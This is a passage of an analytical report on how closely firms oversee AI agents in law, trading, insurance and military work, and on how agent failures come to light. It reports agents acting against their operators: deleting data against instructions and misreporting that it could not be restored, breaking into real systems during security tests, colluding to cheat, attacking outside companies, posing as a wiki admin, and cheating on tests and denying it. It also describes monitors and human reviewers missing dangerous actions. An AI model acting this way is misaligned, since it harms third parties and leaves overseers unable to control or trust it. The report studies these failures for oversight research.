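Large firms with strict procedures have made the same mistakes. On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. Nine days later, the firm apologised to the judge for errors that AI had introduced (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The firm listed around three dozen errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Some were clerical mistakes, but others were invented citations or passages that didn't appear in the cases cited. Mukunda adds that staff had not followed the firm's AI policies and a second review had missed the errors.

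Litigation has an unusual safeguard because opposing lawyers have both the skill and the motive to check everything. Their checking costs money, but courts sometimes make the careless lawyer pay for it. In October, for example, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

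A Delaware case shows why a firm can't just assign the checking to somebody else. In January 2026, Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief containing invented quotations, which the opposing side pointed out five days later. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Judge Lori Will (2026) wrote that a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports it. A lawyer may use AI but can't pass this duty on to a paralegal, let alone to a program. According to Vaquill, the American Bar Association's guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512, also leaves the signing lawyer responsible, though the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task.

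The lawyer who signed the Delaware brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying them himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She spared the firm because it had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

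His first correction removed the quotation marks but left false descriptions of real cases in place. A program can easily look up whether a case exists, and Charlotin has built one that checks references automatically, but somebody still has to read the case to judge whether it supports the argument. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes ten minutes to check, the checking would take five hours and cost over $4,000 at the lowest of Sullivan & Cromwell's associate rates, even when drafting is nearly free.

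The penalties for skipping this work are usually modest. Vaquill found that courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. In the 158 cases that listed a sum, the median was $3,000 and the largest $110,204, which includes payments towards the other side's legal fees. A $3,000 penalty is less than the five hours of checking would cost. Public embarrassment and the fear of losing clients probably give large firms a stronger reason to check. The firm Gordon Rees avoided further sanctions by voluntarily paying more than $55,000 in legal fees, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*.

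When a lawyer files AI errors in court, the client can lose far more than the lawyer. In February 2026, a New York federal judge decided to enter a default judgment against a company in a trademark lawsuit because the company's lawyer kept filing false citations, as Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports. The company lost without a ruling on whether its defence was any good.

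### Why a bad clause can stay hidden for years

No opponent checks a contract in the same way. Each side's lawyers read the draft before it is signed, but both sides want the deal to close, and a clause that seems clear to everyone may still be wrong for a situation nobody has thought of. The flaw has no effect until that situation arises and the parties disagree about what the clause means.

Deals often include terms that don't take effect until years later. When the South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021, it paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's revenue through 2025. A Delaware court ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had broken the contract, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. The problem was Krafton's conduct, not a drafting mistake, but the dates show how long a deal's terms can go untested.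 An error in the formula for the extra payment might have gone unnoticed until someone had to calculate the payment.

Even a firm that drafts many contracts would learn slowly from its mistakes, whereas a trading firm would notice within hours if its program made a harmful mistake in 1% of its orders. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 contracts in a year and puts a harmful clause in 1% of them. If 2% of contracts lead to a dispute each year, the ten flawed contracts will produce about one dispute every five years. By then, the agent could have drafted another 5,000 contracts at the same error rate.

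The delay also shifts the loss onto the client. In New York, a client generally has three years to sue a lawyer for malpractice, counted from the mistake rather than its discovery, unless the lawyer has continued to work on the same matter. If a clause fails in the fifth year, the client may be unable to sue. A law firm that considered only its own liability would therefore have less reason to check clauses that take effect late, though those may need checking most.

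### Assistance or autonomy

Court filings and contracts differ enough to need separate columns.

| | Trading | Court filings | Complicated contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the margin | Trading profits | Fees, and the outcome of the case | Fees, and the value of the deal |
| When an error shows | Seconds for a faulty order, years for a weak strategy | Often days, if the other side checks | Often years |
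| Who bears the loss | The firm or its investors, and other traders if programs collude | The client, and to a lesser extent the lawyer | Mostly the client |
| Autonomy reached | Full for rule-based programs, small live trials for language models | AI drafts, but a lawyer must answer for the result | AI helps with drafting and review |

High fees have led lawyers to use AI mostly as an assistant, with very little autonomy. The legal AI that works with the least supervision is used to chase small debts, sort documents, or help people who have no lawyer. The 885 self-represented people in the US database had often filed AI-generated text that no lawyer had read, and many of them presumably used AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer. The "most valuable first" view predicts almost the opposite. But that view is about agents that cost more than people, and legal AI is cheap, so the evidence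 counts more against the idea that AI gets more autonomy where the stakes are high than against Ord's argument about price.

Fast feedback doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because lawyers still can't leave filings to an agent even though opponents found the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell and Delaware filings within days. More importantly, a broker's software can block a bad order before it reaches the market, but no program can yet be trusted to block a bad legal argument before it reaches the judge. A person therefore has to check the filing, and professional rules make a person responsible for that check.

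Those rules make it hard to tell whether the cost of checking or the models' ability limits autonomy more. Even if models stopped inventing law, a lawyer would still have to answer for every filing. Business contracts would be a cleaner test, because two companies can usually sign one without a lawyer. If ability is the main obstacle, companies should start letting agents negotiate complicated contracts soon after the models become good at it. If checking is the main obstacle, they should start with routine agreements that a manager can read in five minutes and keep paying lawyers for the rest.

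## How much checking high-stakes agents get

Lawyers have to check what they file in court, even when the check costs more than the likely penalty. Most other businesses can decide how closely to watch an agent. The larger losses in high-stakes work give them a reason to check each task more closely and accept fewer errors than they would in safer work. But they also have reasons to check less, because reviewers are often expensive, deadlines are often tight, and much of the loss may fall on people outside the firm.

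### When a check pays

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in a fraction *q* of its tasks, and a reviewer catches a fraction *d* of those mistakes. Each mistake that gets through costs *L*, and the firm bears a share ℓ of that loss. Reviewing a task then saves the firm *qd*ℓ*L* on average. If the review costs *c*, it pays when

qdℓL > c

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its tasks, and a reviewer who costs $200 a task catches 80% of the mistakes. If a mistake costs the firm $10,000, the review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $160 a task, so the firm should skip it. If a mistake costs the firm $50,000, the review saves $800 and is well worth paying for. But if a client bears $40,000 of that loss, the review saves the firm only $160, so the firm drops it even though a mistake does just as much harm.

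The same terms give the highest error rate at which a firm will leave the work unchecked:

q* = c/(dℓL)

Higher stakes make a firm less tolerant of errors in unchecked work. The highest error rate it will accept is 2.5% when a mistake costs the firm $10,000 and 0.5% when a mistake costs $50,000.

The firm can also give the task to a person. In the earlier legal example, the agent saves $250 a task without review and $50 with it. If *s* is that saving and *h* is the lawyer's error rate of 1%, the agent pays as long as its rate of undetected errors is no higher than

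h + s/(ℓL)

A reviewer who catches 80% of an agent's mistakes lets a fifth through, so the agent can make five times as many mistakes as this limit allows and the reviewed work will still meet it.

| Cost of a mistake to the firm | Highest error rate for an unchecked agent | Highest error rate for a checked agent |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| $50,000 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| $500,000 | 1.05% | 5.05% |

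When each mistake costs $50,000, an agent with a 2% error rate is too unreliable to work alone but good enough to work with a reviewer. High stakes therefore don't always require a more accurate agent, as long as the reviewer catches most of the mistakes.

Very high stakes can justify more than one check, but the number of checks rises far more slowly than the stakes. A second reviewer who catches 80% of what the first one missed saves only a fifth as much as the first. If a mistake costs $50,000, the second reviewer saves $160, which is less than the reviewer costs. One check pays for itself once a mistake costs $12,500, a second once it costs $62,500, and a third once it costs $312,500.

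Better agents get less checking. If an agent's error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, checking tasks where a mistake costs $50,000 would save an average of only $160 per task, and the firm would stop doing it. Before the improvement, the reviewer missed a fifth of the agent's mistakes, so 0.4% of tasks went out wrong. The improved agent would get the same share wrong without review, so the firm would save money on review but its clients would be no safer.

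### Why expert work can get fewer checks

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss relative to the cost of the check. A support worker on $25 an hour can check a reply in a minute, for about 42 cents. At the same error and catch rates, that check saves money when a mistake costs more than $26, while the $200 legal check saves money only when a mistake costs more than $12,500. If a bad contract cost $5,000 and a bad reply cost $50, a firm that bore both losses should check the reply but not the contract.

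Delay adds to the cost of a check. If waiting costs a firm $2,000 an hour, a half-hour review costs $1,000 in delay plus $200 for the review itself. The $1,200 total is more than the $800 the review saves. Trading firms rely on automatic limits for this reason.

Catalini and colleagues want the law to make firms bear the rare, very large losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. In the $50,000 example, checking is worth its cost to the firm again once it bears more than a quarter of the loss, though a firm that can't afford to check may stop using the agent instead.

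Firms should check an expensive agent's plan more carefully before it starts, but not necessarily its finished work. If one plan in ten would waste the whole run, reading the plan is worth up to $500 before a $5,000 run and up to 50 cents before a $5 run. Once the work is finished, the firm has spent the $5,000 whether or not anybody reviews the result, so the size of that bill is not a reason to add a $200 review.

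### What people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 998,481 actions by agents that businesses and developers had built on Claude. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

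| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

In these examples, riskier work gets less autonomy. But Anthropic picked each example because it was extreme in either risk or autonomy, and selecting this way can make the two look opposed even if they are unrelated. Across all the groups, few scored high on both, but this is only weak evidence that people watch risky work more closely, because most actions were low-risk.

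The cryptocurrency agents fit the idea that speed reduces oversight, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether their trades were real. The company also suspects that some of the riskiest actions, such as hiding code that steals access keys, came from safety tests.

People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. This is what the rule predicts if complex work costs more to check, though complexity isn't the same as stakes. Similarly, Anthropic's main explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It adds that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who delegate more.

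New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so not every interruption is a safety check.

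Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. People evidently check less as agents improve, although the staff may also have got better at giving instructions.

By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presented a plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. This suggests that people save their attention for the decisions that affect the most work. Users probably rejected some plans because they preferred another approach, so 39% isn't the share of plans that were wrong.

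Many users had stopped looking at individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Still, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, because an attentive reviewer would also approve almost all commands if almost all of them were safe.

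### How often reviewers catch a dangerous command

To find out whether people were reading the approval requests, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

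Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. They also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic tested auto mode, a separate AI check that reviews each action and blocks risky ones, on the same commands. It blocked 937, or 89%, and was equally effective in short and long sessions.

A catch rate this low can make a check cost more than it saves. In the example where a mistake costs $50,000, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes instead of 80% saves $136 instead of $800, which is less than the $200 the review costs. A lawyer reading a contract is doing a very different task from the testers, who clicked through commands, and would surely catch more. But a firm that assumes its reviewers catch 80% of mistakes without measuring it could be paying for reviews that do little more than reassure it.

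Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped very little in this experiment. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

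The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own company's data is at risk, because mistakes in a test environment had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default on most of its plans. It also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that nobody had explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves, which alone could produce a gap.

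The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 such attacks in a test commissioned by Anthropic succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any automatic check could stop an agent from installing an ordinary-looking software package that secretly steals data.

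Speed is a large part of auto mode's appeal. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first. If an engineer's output is worth $120 an hour, a 25% gain is worth $30 an hour, so manual approval would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least $30 of damage an hour.

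An automatic check costs so little that it is worth running even when a mistake would do only minor damage. It can cover routine work that no person would bother to review, leaving people free to examine the plans and commands that matter most. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment didn't measure how carefully people will review those changes after months of rarely being asked.

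### How insurance changes the calculation

Insurance can discourage checking in the same way as passing the loss to a client. If a policy pays 80% of a $50,000 loss, the $200 check saves the firm $160 on average and the insurer $640, so the firm has no reason to pay for it. A premium discount of just over $40 a task would make the check worthwhile for the firm and leave the insurer almost $600 better off, but only if the insurer can verify that the firm does it.

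In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research group, over 90% of businesses were interested in cover for generative AI, and two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But the group found that insurers have trouble verifying the risks. A firm that can't prove it checks its agents carefully will pay much the same premium as one that doesn't check them at all.

Many firms may already have insurance that covers their agents, even though their insurers never priced that risk. Over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, according to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it benefits if businesses decide that their ordinary policies are inadequate. But if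 the estimate is even roughly right, most premiums don't yet depend on how well a firm supervises its agents.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard exclusions for US liability policies, which remove cover for various kinds of injury and property damage caused by generative AI. These exclusions have little effect on cover for losses from trading or faulty contracts, because such losses are purely financial and usually fall under professional liability insurance. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

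A firm that loses its insurance cover bears the whole $50,000 again, so it should either bring back the check or stop using the agent. An exclusion can therefore lead to more checking, but not when the loss falls on a client who never finds the mistake, because the firm wouldn't have made a claim anyway.

It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions, and *Insurance Journal* could not establish the number in July. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* maintains that the market has not turned to broad exclusions, and advises firms to have people review high-stakes AI output. In October, the chief executive of Marsh warned that broad exclusions would create confusion and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Aon and Marsh are brokers, which earn money by arranging cover. Rosanes cites a survey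 in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses. Those losses could have led to few claims if they were small or if the clients' policies didn't cover them.

A more direct solution is for the insurer to do the checking. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a startup, Harbor, has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. A company that pays for both the checking and the covered losses has good reason to find the right amount of checking. But Harbor was only starting out in October, so its plan is evidence of what insurers might do rather than of how firms supervise agents now.

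### What European law will require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act calls high-risk, in proportion to each system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

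The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. A profit-seeking firm would rarely pay for the second check unless the law required it, because most of the harm from a false match falls on the person misidentified.

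None of these duties applies yet, so Article 14 doesn't require any of the checking European firms do in 2026. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the duties start doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly.

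The high-risk list also leaves out much of the work this report covers. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Neither trading nor ordinary legal practice is among them. An agent that negotiates a billion-dollar merger generally wouldn't count as high-risk, though one that helps a judge research a case could. The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and large sums of money don't bring a system under it. Banks that use a high-risk system can meet the duty to monitor it by following existing financial rules.

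Even where the duties apply, regulators will find it hard to tell good oversight from bad. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on AI suppliers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Anthropic's experiment supports this argument, since the testers' catch rate fell as the requests piled up, and reminding them of the bias would not have reduced the number of requests.

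*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess a requirement like this. A regulator can confirm that a firm has appointed a trained reviewer, but the reviewer might catch 80% of mistakes or 5%. One way to find out is to plant known errors in the work, as Anthropic did. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the firm has a reasonable estimate of *d* and can work out whether the check is worth its cost.

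### When speed is the point

The AI Act exempts military systems, where the stakes can be highest. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab.

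A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. The time spent on each target can't be inferred from this rate, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. But such a system is meant to act faster than an opponent, so every minute of checking reduces its advantage, and the people who die from a mistake are outside the organisation that makes it. Under the rule for firms, both conditions reduce checking, though an army also has legal and moral duties that don't appear in a calculation of its own losses.

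The cause of the Minab strike remains in dispute. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). If the main problem was old intelligence, studying the same information for longer might not have revealed the school, and only checking it against newer information would have helped. If people ignored warnings, the failure came after somebody had already caught the error. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

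## Where agents' failures come to light

The strike on Minab became public because it killed so many people. Most failures by AI agents do far less harm, and many never become public. A list of known failures is therefore a poor guide to where agents fail most, since it leaves out failures that people missed or kept quiet.

### Mistakes and alignment failures

An agent makes an honest mistake when it does the wrong thing because it misread the situation or lacked the ability. In an alignment failure, it knowingly or recklessly acts against the wishes of the people it works for. More capable agents should make fewer honest mistakes, but their alignment failures can be worse.

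Two coding agents destroyed data in July 2025. In one case, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files, which overwrote one another. The error was unintentional, like most of the invented citations in court filings.

The other agent came from the software company Replit. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was trying it out when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. This looks like an alignment failure because the agent acted against a clear instruction, although models sometimes lose track of instructions in long sessions.

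Neither man was using the agent for especially valuable work. Both noticed the damage quickly and had no reason to keep quiet about it.

### How many failures become known

The number of failures that the public can expect to hear about is

K = N × q × d × r

Here *N* is the number of agent runs, *q* is the share that fail, *d* is the chance that somebody notices a failure, and *r* is the chance that a noticed failure becomes public. The next table uses invented numbers and leaves out disclosure by setting *r* to 1.

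| | Low-stakes work | High-stakes work |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that somebody notices | 10% | 90% |
| Known failures | 100 | 9 |

Low-stakes work produces eleven times as many known failures as high-stakes work, even though each high-stakes run is ten times as likely to fail and people watch it much more closely. If the runs are spread evenly over a year, the first known failure comes after about four days on average in low-stakes work and about six weeks in high-stakes work. High-stakes work would need more than 11,000 runs to produce as many known failures as low-stakes work.

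Even researchers with a full record of what an agent did can miss failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and it describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The US standards agency NIST gives a similar warning about its own counts. Researchers can't rely on asking the agent either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A business that keeps fewer records will probably miss more failures.

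### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from another machine. The prompts described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the cyberattack safeguards in its released models. No prompt specified which systems were part of the exercise.

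| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped once its reasoning recognised that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
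| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The malicious package did limited damage. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, and the public repository removed the package within an hour.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, which it calls biased reasoning, and pursued the task despite the possible harm, which it calls recklessness.

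The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model's reasoning clearly treated such information as real in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real, but was about as likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the real internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

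Opus 4.7 failed differently. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Agents also seem to follow instructions less reliably as they work. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A firm that states its rules only at the start of a task lasting many hours may get less protection from them than it expects.

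Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. That is reassuring, but in one experiment Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told its operators wouldn't see them, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, though Anthropic found no concealment, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

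Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

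The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, summarise an investigation by METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared message board to try to cheat on a test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board.

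### Valuable work, outside access or close attention

These cases could have arisen because the work was valuable, because the agents could reach outside systems, or because testers were looking for trouble.

The value of the work explains the least about where failures come to light. Finding real security flaws can be very valuable, which is one reason developers test for it so often, but the secret in a practice exercise is worth nothing. Some failures came from even more mundane tasks. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

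Outside access explains much more, because an agent in a sealed test environment can't break into anybody else's systems. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. By contrast, Anthropic initially found three incidents in 141,006 of its own runs. The two rates show how much the failure rate can depend on what an agent can access, although they aren't directly comparable, since many of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet and its figure covers several models.

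Ortutay notes that critics of the industry blame poor security for many of these incidents. That fairly explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked real organisations. The models had been told to attack something as part of the exercises, which is why Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

We know about these cases because people looked closely. Anthropic didn't find the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, until August, because its first search missed a set of runs. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, which is evidence that similar break-ins are not common in its testing. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that sabotaged an experiment inside a closed system.

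People outside the laboratories sometimes notice a failure but cannot tell who caused it. The research organisation Transluce found that AI agents had made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

A developer may know about a failure and not disclose it. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point posing as its administrator. OpenAI did not disclose this, and it became public through a Reuters report in September (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Collins puts the delay at weeks (2026, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*), while Moody thinks OpenAI had known for many months (2026, *AI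 Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*).

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Tests that give many models the same tasks avoid some of these problems, because the number of runs is known and someone examines each one. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published such a comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

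| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is 78 times the lowest, far more than the tenfold gap between high-stakes and low-stakes work in the invented example. A firm's choice of model could therefore affect its failure rate more than the kind of work it automates. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated most, is also far cheaper than the leading models. If firms use models like it to save money on routine work, that work will have both the most runs and the highest failure rates. But one cheap model doesn't establish a pattern, and Gray Swan's scenarios may offer more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does.

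Cheating on small tasks may also be a warning about larger ones, a view quoted in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that the consequences could get worse even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. The link between cheating on small tasks and on larger ones is so far only a plausible inference. Gray Swan's rates come from tests, and no comparable figures exist for trading desks, law firms or the laboratories' own research.

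### What outsiders can see inside the laboratories

The laboratories' own use of agents deserves particular attention because the work is valuable, it involves the most capable models, and a failure could affect every later model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its main claims that catastrophic harm from outside use is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developers choose to show them.

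In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

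Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone reading only the public version could easily overestimate *d*, the chance that Anthropic would notice a failure.

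METR had more access for its later work, but readers can't check most of the reasons for its conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

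Anthropic discloses some embarrassing failures of its own. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had overlooked a gap in one of its automatic misuse filters for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists another disclosed case, in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A developer's record can look worse than a competitor's simply because it discloses more, so Anthropic's four published incidents are not evidence that its models are more dangerous than others.

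### What the law makes public

Two US states have passed laws requiring developers to report some failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

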